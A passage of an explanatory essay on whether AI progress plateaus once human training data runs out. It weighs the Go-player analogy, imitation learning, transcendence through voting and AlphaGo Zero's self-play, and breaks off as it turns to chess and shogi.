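# Does AI progress plateau when training data runs out? The Go-player analogy and the case for self-play

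## How learning systems depend on data, and what the Go-player analogy says

Machine-learning systems get their abilities from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, begins as a network of numerical parameters with random values. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the network predicts human writing well. The model reads text in units called tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word. Developers have made models more capable partly by using more computing power and partly by adding more text, but the amount of text people have written is limited.

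In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) judge that developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the high-quality data sources that can still improve a strong system. David Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on learning by trial and reward. If they are right, AI progress might plateau, meaning that capability would level off and stay level. One argument that this will happen uses an analogy with a Go player.

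### The analogy as an argument

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Suppose a player beats everyone at the local club, then everyone in the country, then the world champion. According to the argument, players improve by facing play better than their own, and the supply of such play is finite because there are only so many players. On this view, the player stops improving after beating the last of them.

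For AI, human text and demonstrations (records of people carrying out a task) take the place of the opponents. A model improves by training on writing and work that are better than it can yet produce. People have produced a finite amount of both, so once the model has learned what they contain, it stops improving, somewhere around the level of the best people.

It is easy to accept that studying better play helps players improve. The essayist Karlsson relates that human professionals improved about 18 months after AlphaGo, when the release of an open-source Go engine gave them stronger play to study. But the analogy's conclusion requires a stronger premise, that players improve only through better play from outside. People also learn without a stronger opponent, by reviewing their lost games or working out positions alone. The dispute is mostly about how far that kind of learning can go.

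The premise that the supply runs out is also ambiguous. The champion has run out of opponents who can teach them anything more, while a developer runs out of text when there are no more pages to add. A model that has passed once through every usable page may have learned only part of what those pages contain, just as someone may lose one game to each living master and remain a mediocre player.

Text is also only loosely comparable to an opponent. A Go opponent shows the player better moves, and the result of the game shows whether the player's own moves were good. Text can show a model better examples, but it provides no feedback on the model's own attempts.

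### Where the training signal comes from

What a system can learn depends on its training signal, the information that determines how each round of training changes its parameters. Suppose that in the middle of a Go game, Black has two sensible moves, one in the corner and one on the side. Of 100 strong players, 70 would choose the corner and 30 the side, even though Black wins 55 games in 100 after the side move and 50 in 100 after the corner move.

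In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, so it encounters the Go position only in writing. A magazine column might contain "Black should now play in the", and the model assigns a probability to each token that could follow. The columnist wrote "corner", so training adjusts the parameters slightly to make "corner" more probable. This reduces the loss, the measure of prediction error. Every token in every document provides such a correction without human labeling, which is why pre-training can use so much text. The model becomes good at predicting what people write about such positions.

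Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce what human demonstrators did, so here the data are the games themselves. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained an AlphaGo network this way on 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions held back from training it predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best system from other research groups. The lecture notes *AlphaGo* write the loss for this kind of training as

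L(θ) = −Σ log π(a* | s; θ)

where s is a position, a* is the move the human made there, and π is the probability that a network with parameters θ gave to that move. For the example position the loss is lowest when the network gives the corner 0.7 and the side 0.3. The winner of the game appears nowhere in the formula, so the experts' mistake passes straight into the network. The notes conclude that such a network can be only as good as the people it copies.

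Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, uses the outcome of the network's own choices. The network tries a move, the game runs to its end, and every move the network made gets the same score z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues changed the parameters ρ in the direction

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

where p is the probability of the chosen move a. The rule makes the moves of won games more probable and the moves of lost games less so. In the example, the side move earns 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 per game on average and the corner move earns nothing, so over many games the network drifts towards the side, against the advice of 70 experts in 100.

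The drift is slow because each game gives only one result. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode (2026), Jang, a robotics researcher who had rebuilt AlphaGo, imagines two evenly matched programs playing 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 to 49 because of a single clever move. A method that simply reinforces whatever the winner did loses that move among nearly 30,000 others that teach nothing. Language models have the same difficulty. A verifier, such as a set of software tests, decides whether an attempt succeeded, and one pass or fail may cover an answer of more than 100,000 tokens.

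How much the network can learn from a result also depends on its opponent. Suppose it practises only against a club player whom it now beats every time. It scores +1 whether it plays the corner move or the side move, so the results no longer show which move is better. The Go player in the analogy has the same problem. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, copies of the system supply the opponents or the problems. The opponent then gets stronger whenever the learner does, so the games stay close, and a move that wins 55 games in 100 can still be distinguished from one that wins 50.

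Silver and colleagues tried this with the network they had trained on human games. They copied it and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The copy then won more than 80% of its games against the original, so a network of that size could learn more about Go than it had learned from the human games it started with. The human games were still useful in the complete program, where the weaker network trained only on them was better at choosing which moves to examine further. The researchers presumed that this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on a single best one.

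A Go program can get a richer training signal by looking ahead. In the method Jang describes, a search explores many continuations of the possible moves, finds which moves tend to lead to better positions, and corrects the network's probabilities for that decision. The network is then trained to produce the corrected probabilities without searching. This gives every move its own training target, even in a lost game. The correction is an improvement only if the program can judge who is ahead in the positions the search reaches, which it learns to do from finished games with a definite winner.

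### What "plateau" can mean

A prediction that AI will plateau can mean that progress will slow, that one training method will reach its limit, or that progress will stop near human level. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Slower gains are the mildest of these outcomes. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini writes that he would not be surprised if the best models in five years were better only in "normal" ways, cheaper and more capable but not enough to upend the world. He also would not be surprised by a far more dramatic outcome. Even in the "normal" future, capabilities rise every year, and nothing prevents them from eventually passing the best human performance.

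Silver and Sutton argue that progress that comes only from supervised learning on human data, which means fitting a model to examples that people supplied, is demonstrably slowing. Their claim is about this method rather than AI progress in general, and the same paper predicts agents with superhuman abilities, provided they learn mainly from their own experience. The AlphaGo networks of 2016 illustrate the point on a small scale, since changing the training signal brought large gains without any change to the network's structure.

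A method can also run short of data without any visible slowdown in the field as a whole. According to *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, the shortage of good internet text made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. This is a judgement, since nobody can directly check how fast progress would have been with more text.

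The Go-player analogy predicts that progress will stop near human level, but slow progress is only weak evidence for this. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* estimates that programs surpassed human beginners by 1987 and the best humans in 2017, so they took about three decades to cross the human range but still exceeded it. Fast progress is equally weak evidence against a stop, because a learner that copies experts might improve very quickly until it matches them and then stop. Better evidence for the prediction would be progress that stops near human level under several different training methods while computing power keeps growing.

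### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data", like "plateau", is ambiguous. Forethought distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage, and each needs a different remedy.

Quantity means more of the same kind of material, such as more articles like those on Wikipedia or more programming exercises at a difficulty the developer already has. Quality means material that teaches the same skills but demonstrates them better, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems. Removing bad examples also raises average quality but reduces quantity. Coverage means including skills that are missing from the data. For example, the training data may contain thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of anyone building one.

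The champion in the analogy can still find any number of weaker opponents, but a thousand more games against them would help very little, so the champion is limited by the quality of the games rather than the quantity. Estimates of when developers will use up the internet's public text measure quantity, so they bear on the analogy less directly than they seem to. Forethought thinks limits on both quantity and quality already somewhat reduce what developers gain from larger pre-training runs.

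On quality, the essay describes a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that a developer can easily derive from human experts and the things they have made. Below the ceiling, developers can improve their data by finding and extracting what already exists. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations. Above the ceiling, developers have to construct data better than any that people have produced, which is harder. In the hypothetical period the essay considers, when AI systems take over AI research, Forethought expects progress to slow once, as data quality crosses the ceiling, but not to stop, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Forethought adds that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, so if progress there has not slowed, the effect must be small.

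Silver and Sutton add that data above the ceiling has to get better as the learner does, since a strong enough learner will soon outgrow any fixed procedure for producing examples. A Go opponent who improves alongside the player meets that condition, unlike an archive of old games, however large.

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that training data has gaps in coverage. For most work, the available text describes the job, comments on it or gives advice, but doesn't record the steps someone took to do it. Training a model on this text is like training a chess program on chess commentary instead of chess games. Computer code is the major exception, because the text is the work. Reed adds that better sample efficiency, meaning more learning from a given amount of data, doesn't help where there is no relevant data. Forethought agrees that these gaps exist but is more hopeful about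 filling them. It calculates that if 1,000 people in a given job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years' worth of experience.

### Where the positions part

Those who accept the analogy hold that a system trained on human work will level off near the best of that work. Proponents of self-play reply that a learner can act as its own opponent. Their main example is AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength without using any human games, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Others, including Reed, accept that this worked in Go but doubt that it carries over, because few tasks show a learner as clearly whether it has succeeded. They think learners lack feedback, which more text would not provide.

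The three disagree about whether a learner needs examples better than its own work or only a reliable score, and about how many useful tasks can provide such a score. Part of the disagreement can be tested with evidence on how far developers can stretch the text they have, whether gains from self-play level off in games, whether language models can improve by working on problems they set themselves, and what happened to capabilities as human text became scarce.

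## The case that learners stop near the level of their teachers

Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist who studied computer science, suspects that on many tasks AI systems will level off around human performance because they will have reached the frontier of human knowledge, even if plenty of text remains unread. He made this argument in November 2023 in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an essay for his newsletter Understanding AI. It is a stronger argument for a plateau than the common one that developers will run out of text.

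### The frontier of knowledge

Lee imagines a gifted physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks. She learns quickly until then because Newton, Maxwell, Einstein and Bohr have already made the discoveries. Another 180 textbooks would contain many more words but very little physics new to her, so they would not give her a superhuman understanding of the subject. Beyond the frontier she has to make her own discoveries, so her understanding advances much more slowly.

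Lee compares a language model to a student who learns slowly and often needs thousands of documents to begin to understand a topic. He expects later models to learn more from each document, in which case the shortage of text could turn out not to be real. But such a model would only reach the frontier sooner, so better sample efficiency would address the worry about running out of text without answering Lee's argument.

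Lee thinks chess has misled people about what happens next. Its rules are fixed and both players see the whole board, so a program with more computing power can look further ahead and play better. He considers knowledge at least as important as computing power for translating a document, inventing a technology or running an organisation, and new knowledge often comes from trial and error in the physical world. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials in his search for a good light-bulb filament.

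Lee's "plateau" is therefore the level that systems reach by learning what people already know, after which they keep improving, but more slowly. He says that humans have no "special sauce" and that AI may eventually surpass them at almost all cognitive tasks. The student example doesn't show how slow the later gains would be. Her progress slows because research takes one person a long time. A system running as thousands of copies might do the same research much faster, unless most of the work needs laboratories, machines and other people's help, as Lee believes it does.

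In *Language models*, Misra (2025), a professor at Columbia University, makes a stronger claim through a thought experiment that grew out of a podcast discussion with the investor Martin Casado. Misra holds that a language model trained on the physics written before 1915 would never derive Einstein's relativity, even with unlimited computing power. Misra argues that it could refine Newtonian approximations and connect existing results in creative ways, but could not reject absolute time and propose spacetime, because that requires a new conceptual structure.

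The thought experiment needs an earlier cut-off date. Einstein gave up absolute time in 1905 and Hermann Minkowski introduced spacetime in 1908, so the training text would already contain both ideas. The larger problem is that the thought experiment illustrates the position without supporting it, because someone who thinks a model could invent spacetime will imagine the opposite result.

Go programs surpassed their human teachers by playing against themselves, which is an apparent counterexample. The blogger JustisMills replies in a footnote to *The Data Wall is Important* (2024) that text prediction lacks the signal of victory that a game supplies. For a text predictor, "winning" means guessing what a person wrote next, and it is unclear what self-play would be. The model could generate text and train on it, but if it greatly overestimated how often people say "fiddle dee dee", the phrase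 would be too common in the new text. Training the next model on that text would reinforce the error, and the model's other weaknesses would grow in the same way.

This is a good objection to using self-play to generate more text to predict. It is much weaker where a verifier can check the model's work, as software tests do for code, because passing the tests is a signal of success, like winning a game.

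### The record of human Go

Professional Go offers some evidence on whether learners stop at the level of their teachers, because before AlphaGo the best players had no one stronger to learn from. In a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to grade professional moves from 1950 onwards. The program estimates the chance of winning after the player's move and after its own preferred move, and a small difference means the player's move was good. Average quality hardly changed between 1950 and the mid-2010s, then rose. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that players also tried more new openings after that point.

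*Computers and chess masters*, an article on AI and elite players, cites figures from a study by Choi and colleagues. Move quality was stable until a free deep-learning engine came out in 2017. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, then levelled off. In a natural experiment, Go players in the Korean army, who could not use the engine, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This suggests that access to the engine caused the rise.

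Karlsson's essay on this research originally claimed that within a few years the weakest professionals were better than the strongest had been before AI. He corrected it after the writer Gwern pointed out that the graph showed the average across all players, and that the band around the line showed the uncertainty of that average rather than the spread between players. The graph also does not show that the top players had stopped improving during the flat decades, because an average can stay level while the best players improve and weaker ones join the profession.

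*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, over 300 years of recorded games, human moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Matching a strong program is only a rough measure of quality, but the trend suggests that people were slowly getting better with only other people to learn from.

Defenders of the plateau can still point out that the average quality of professional Go play stayed flat for more than six decades, jumped when a stronger teacher arrived, and soon levelled off again. The flat decades are also evidence against the idea that feedback alone produces improvement, since professionals played each other constantly and every game had a clear winner.

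Their opponents can reply that the players levelled off far below what the game allows. On the Elo scale of playing strength, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. *Opening strategies* reports that no human has exceeded 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The stronger teacher that lifted human play was also a program that had already surpassed it. The professionals did more than copy that program. Shin and colleagues attributed about 40% of the improvement to moves that players could have memorised from the program, and the other 60% to moves that differed from its choices.

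The record of human Go players is good evidence that a community of experts can stay at the same skill level for decades without having reached any limit set by the task itself. It is weaker evidence about machines, because a program can play far more games in training than a professional plays in a career.

### Why a copy can outplay the originals

The plateau argument moves from "trained on humans" to "limited to humans". Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this step is valid. They say that a model transcends its teachers if it earns a higher average reward than the best of them. Suppose k players all face the same kinds of position, and the model learns to reproduce their moves perfectly. If R is the average reward, then

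R(model) = (1/k) · [R(player 1) + … + R(player k)] ≤ R(best player)

since an average cannot be greater than the largest number in it. A model that chooses each move as often as its teachers did cannot beat the best of them.

A small example shows how a model can get past this limit. Ten players of equal strength record their games. In every position, seven of them find the best move and three blunder, each in a different way. Different players blunder in different positions, so each player finds the best move 70% of the time. A model trained to imitate them gives the best move a probability of 0.7 and each blunder 0.1. If it picks moves in those proportions, it also finds the best move 70% of the time.

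But developers can change how the model picks moves. A setting called temperature, written τ, raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the best move gets 0.49 and each blunder 0.01, so the best move's probability is about 94% after rescaling. At τ = 0.25 it is 99.9%. Near zero the model always plays the most popular move, which is equivalent to having the ten players vote on every move. It then plays the best move in every position, although no teacher did so in more than 70% of them.

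Real mistakes are less neatly arranged, but a vote still helps if they are independent. If there are only two candidate moves and each player has a 60% chance of choosing the better one, the majority is right about 68% of the time with five players, 85% with 25, and 98% with 101.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained three small language models on game records from the website Lichess, written out as text. The first model got only games by players rated up to 1,000, the second up to 1,300 and the third up to 1,500, on a scale similar to Elo. The models were never given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at three levels of difficulty. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500.

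Most of that gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1,000 model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the voting explanation, because a weak player often plays reasonably well until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different places.

The 1,500 model did not play better than its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were not varied enough. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied less in the 1,500 set than in the sets with lower limits. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player who makes random mistakes. A vote among weaker players cannot supply knowledge that only the stronger player has. Zhang and colleagues say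 that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

### Where voting stops helping

Voting removes mistakes that teachers make independently, but not mistakes that most of them share. In the earlier Go example, 70 of 100 strong players choose the weaker corner move, and the group wins 51.5% of games on average. A model that always plays the most popular move chooses the corner move every time and wins 50%, slightly less than its average teacher. In the two-move example, if each player had only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 players would be right about 2% of the time.

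Strong Go players do seem to have shared mistakes of this kind. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, said "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" after losing 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017. If he was right, a player who always made the move that most professionals voted for would have played well by human standards and still lost to AlphaGo.

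When teachers make different mistakes, however, a model can outperform them even if they are quite poor. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about them. When each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. About 20 experts gave the right answer to a typical question, and the other 80 gave many different wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common one.

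Abreu and colleagues note that outside the laboratory, people who don't know a subject often share the same misconception. A model can then do better by relying on the people who know the subject, if they write about it more than others do. In another experiment, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model still became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

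This changes what "human level" means in Lee's argument. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, separates several senses of "superhuman". The weaker ones require a system to make smaller errors than the average person, the average of everybody's answers, or the best single person. Cunningham thinks a system that imitates people can easily meet all of these by reducing noise and combining expertise. The sense he calls super-strong requires the system to beat whichever person is best on each question, such as the hydrologist on water and the entomologist on insects.

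If imitation levels off at Lee's frontier, the limit of human knowledge, it will still level off above every individual human. A model that had learned everything people know would answer like a specialist in every field, which no person can do.

Cunningham could not find a clear case of super-strong performance by a language model when he wrote in 2023. He points out that some tests could never reveal one. If a sentence means what people take it to mean, human judgement decides the right answer, so a computer can be more consistent than individual readers but not more correct than all of them together.

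### Going beyond what any teacher knows

To surpass all its teachers by imitating them, a model would have to produce something that none of them could. The easiest way is to combine their knowledge. If one expert knows who founded a town and another knows where that person was born, a model trained on both might work out where the town's founder was born, although neither expert could.

Abreu and colleagues tested questions like this with a larger model. The model had learned almost all the single facts but answered only 34% of the combined questions, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Rewording the training paragraphs in several ways raised the score to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate step before answering, it scored over 60%. A model can therefore combine what different people know, but it can also learn both halves of an answer and still fail to put them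 together. The experiment also did not test what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, the kind of originality that Misra had in mind.

Ilya Sutskever was more optimistic in March 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person existed, the model might be able to extrapolate from data about ordinary people. To predict their writing well, he argued, a model has to learn about the thoughts, feelings and ideas that produce it, and can then work out how someone with a different mix of characteristics would behave. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

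The argument is most plausible when the imaginary person combines abilities that real people have separately, and less so when that person must be better than everyone at a single thing, because the model would have to continue a trend past the last example. The chess models cannot settle this because they had no information about ratings, so nobody could ask them to play like someone rated 2,000. Sutskever later became more doubtful about how well models generalise. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he suggested that poor generalisation might help explain why models do better on tests than in real work.

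Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), make a different argument in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online answer to readers. They think an AI could learn general patterns of thought from people and then use them faster and with fewer mistakes. One of their examples is AlphaGo, which trained on human games and beat the best humans. This example doesn't fully support their argument, because AlphaGo also improved through self-play and searched ahead during its games.

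Their better example is the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s without discovering the laws behind them. A model trained only on texts written up to 1601 might have to predict the next position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Modeling Brahe's beliefs would help only a little, because the planet's real motion determined what he wrote. Training would therefore reward any part of the model that captured that motion, including any part that captured the laws Brahe never found.

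Cunningham had used a similar example and noticed that the answer would depend on how the prompt was worded. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, such a model should answer as an astronomer of the period would, mistakes included. But if it is given the words "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the best continuation is where Venus will actually appear. A model could therefore contain knowledge its teachers lacked and still give their wrong answer to a direct question.

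Yudkowsky made the general point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that the difficulty of predicting human text is not capped at human intelligence. Some web page probably lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The person who wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts it from left to right has to factor each product, which is far harder when the primes are large.

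Commenters on Yudkowsky's post disputed some of his reasoning, including the claim that the training task is harder than being a human, but several accepted that text prediction keeps rewarding greater ability beyond human level. If it does, imitation does not logically have to stop at that level, but this does not show that a real model, with limited size and training, will get much further. For example, Yudkowsky did not expect any GPT model to factor large numbers, however many lists of primes it read.

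Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models had not quite reached this point when they wrote. They cite research in which models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics, which is close to a direct test of the Brahe example. In a later note they add that AI systems have since done novel mathematical work and outperformed human mathematicians in some ways. Such results make Misra's view that models only move around within existing ideas harder to defend. But they are weaker evidence about imitation alone, because developers now also train models by reinforcement learning.

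## The case that self-play supplies its own opponents

Programmers tried self-play long before AlphaGo. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) traces the idea to the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that learned partly by playing one version of itself against another. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also of IBM, built a backgammon program that reached expert level by playing itself. Go was harder, and two programs that learned it through self-play before AlphaGo, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level.

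AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Both versions had begun by copying human games. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and used no human games. When DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented it, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". If they were right, the champion in the Go-player analogy can keep improving without a stronger teacher, because a learner can produce play above its current level and then learn from it. Whether other AI systems can do the same depends on how AlphaGo Zero did it.

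### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Its input is a position s, which consists of the stones on the board now, where they stood over the previous seven moves, and whose turn it is. The network outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win, from −1 (the player to move will certainly lose) to +1 (that player will certainly win). Training starts with random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

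The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a tree search, which looks ahead by building a branching record of possible continuations. For each move a in the tree, the program stores the network's probability P, the number of visits N (how often the search has tried the move), and Q, the average of the network's win estimates for the positions the move led to. Each simulation starts at the current position and keeps following the move with the highest value of

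Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √(visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where k is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. Q favours moves that have led to good positions. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N grows. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the new estimate in the Q of every move along the path. According to Silver and colleagues in their 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, the program ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

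The moves that the search visits most are usually much stronger than the network's first choices, even though the search relies on the same network, because a position is often easier to judge a few moves later. A group of stones that looked safe may by then be lost, and the network can detect the loss even if it didn't predict it. Averaging over many positions also cancels some of the network's errors, and when a simulation reaches the end of the game, the rules determine the exact result.

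The program converts the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π, and uses them to choose its move. It then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends. The rules determine the result z, which is again +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, seen from the side of the player to move. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

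The first term is the squared error of the win estimate. The middle term is a sum over all moves and is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the search's probabilities π. In the last term, θ is the network's parameters, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a constant, 0.0001. This term penalises large parameter values, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual games. The updated network then guides the search in the next games, and the cycle repeats.

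### One position in numbers

Suppose that a choice like the earlier one, between a corner move and a side move, comes up at move 20 of a self-play game, with a centre move as a third option. With invented numbers, the search might go like this:

| Move | Network's probability p | Average estimate Q | Visits N | New target π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.60 | 0.00 | 376 | 0.235 |
| Side | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1,200 | 0.750 |
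| Centre | 0.10 | −0.20 | 24 | 0.015 |

The search tries the corner first because the network gives it a higher probability. The positions that follow turn out to be even, while those after the side move average 0.10, or a 55% chance of winning. The corner's bonus shrinks as its visits accumulate, and the search uses most of the remaining simulations on the side move. Dividing each move's visit count by 1,600 gives the target.

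The middle term of the loss is 1.06 with the network's old probabilities. It would fall to 0.62 if p matched π exactly, so training raises the side move's probability from 0.30 towards 0.75, whether or not the player wins this game. The game's result trains the win estimate, v, instead. If v was 0 and the player won, the squared error is 1, and training moves v up a little. If players win 55 out of 100 games from similar positions, the average squared error is lowest at v = 0.10.

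The next time such a position comes up, the search starts by favouring the side move and can use its simulations to look for an even better one. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang described this as putting the first 1,000 steps of search into the network, so that the next 1,000 begin from a stronger starting point. He called the search's output "improved labels", because the network is still learning to copy examples, but the examples are better than its own play. He also noted that this stops working if the search returns exactly the probabilities the network had already given, because the network then has nothing new to copy.

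### What takes the teacher's place

A good Go teacher shows the student better moves, can tell who is winning, and is a worthwhile opponent. AlphaGo Zero got its better moves from extra computation. After 40 days of training, the network playing without search had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the 2015 program that beat Fan Hui. The same network with five seconds of search per move was rated 5,185. If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search. A program that plays that much better when it spends more time on each move can learn from its own stronger play, even if no other player is as strong.

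The results came from the rules of the game. AlphaGo Zero had an exact description of which moves are legal, what position each move produces and who has won at the end. Scoring took some work even in Go, because human players usually stop before the board is settled and use judgement to agree on which stones are dead. Silver and colleagues therefore used Tromp-Taylor scoring rules in training, which a computer can apply to any final position without judgement.

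The program played against a copy of itself, which kept the games close. The result of a game that either side is equally likely to win carries one bit of information, compared with only about 0.08 bits when one side wins 99% of the time. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, told Quanta Magazine, "Anytime you discover a small thing, your opponent immediately uses it against you." But a copy also has the same blind spots, which later caused trouble for self-play programs.

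To keep the standard of play rising, the researchers tested each new version of the network in 400 games against the best version so far, and used the new one to generate training games only if it won more than 55%. A new version that was only as strong as the current best would pass about 2% of the time, so few versions passed by luck.

People still contributed a great deal to the design. They matched the network's structure to the grid of the board. Because a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected, they also got eight training positions from each one played. But they gave the program no examples of good play and no advice about strategy.

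### How strong it became

In the first of two training runs from scratch, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours, it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, the two programs played a match under the same conditions as the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

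AlphaGo Zero's second training run used a network twice as deep as the first, and the program played 29 million games against itself in 40 days. It then won 89 games and lost 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals in January 2017.

| Program | Did training start from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
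| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |

Self-play accounts for only part of the improvement, because the 100–0 result reflects a much better network as well as a better way of learning. When Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Lee's network design and the new one on the same set of games, the new design played about 1,200 Elo points better. Master is a closer comparison, since it used the same learning method and network design as Zero but started from human games. Zero's lead of 327 points suggests that human games were not necessary to reach this level. The lead does not show that the human games did harm, because Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board that Zero did not.

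On the way to this level, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, as beginners do, and after 19 hours its play took some account of which groups could survive. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored variations that nobody had known. Its order of learning differed from that of people, who learn early about ladders, simple chases that can run across the board. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

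### The network that copied people

In the most direct test of imitation against self-play, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to imitate human games from an online Go server. It played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting self-play from random moves.

The human-trained network was still better at predicting human moves. On a separate set of professional games, its top choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. Yet it was the weaker player, as one would expect if copying people also copies their mistakes. The comparison is a little unfair to imitation, since the online games came from amateurs, and training on professional games might have produced a stronger player.

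Silver and colleagues write in the paper's main text that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who would win professional games, but the errors they list are lower for AlphaGo Zero (0.177) than for the human-trained network (0.207). The listed errors fit the rest of the evidence better, since a stronger player should be a better judge of who is ahead.

In *A ceiling for human expertise*, the blogger Gavin Leech infers that even the best human Go players choose a suboptimal move at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero plays far better than professionals and disagrees with them on about half of all moves. He expects experts in more complicated fields to do no better, since Go gives players fast and objective feedback.

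This inference is hasty. The network trained to copy people also failed to predict 46% of professional moves, and those misses cannot all be professional mistakes. Many positions have several good moves, and strong players choose differently among them. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the three-day version, yet it agreed with professionals slightly more often, 51.3% of the time. Leech acknowledges that his argument treats the moves in a game as independent, which they are not. Still, the match results make it fairly clear that the best human play leaves a lot of room for improvement.

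### Chess and shogi

One success in Go might have depended on something peculiar to the game. Its rules are the same everywhere on the board, which suits the kind of network DeepMind used, and every game has a winner. Chess has draws, pieces that move in different ways, and pawns that only move forward. In shogi, or Japanese chess, players can also put captured pieces back on the board as their own.

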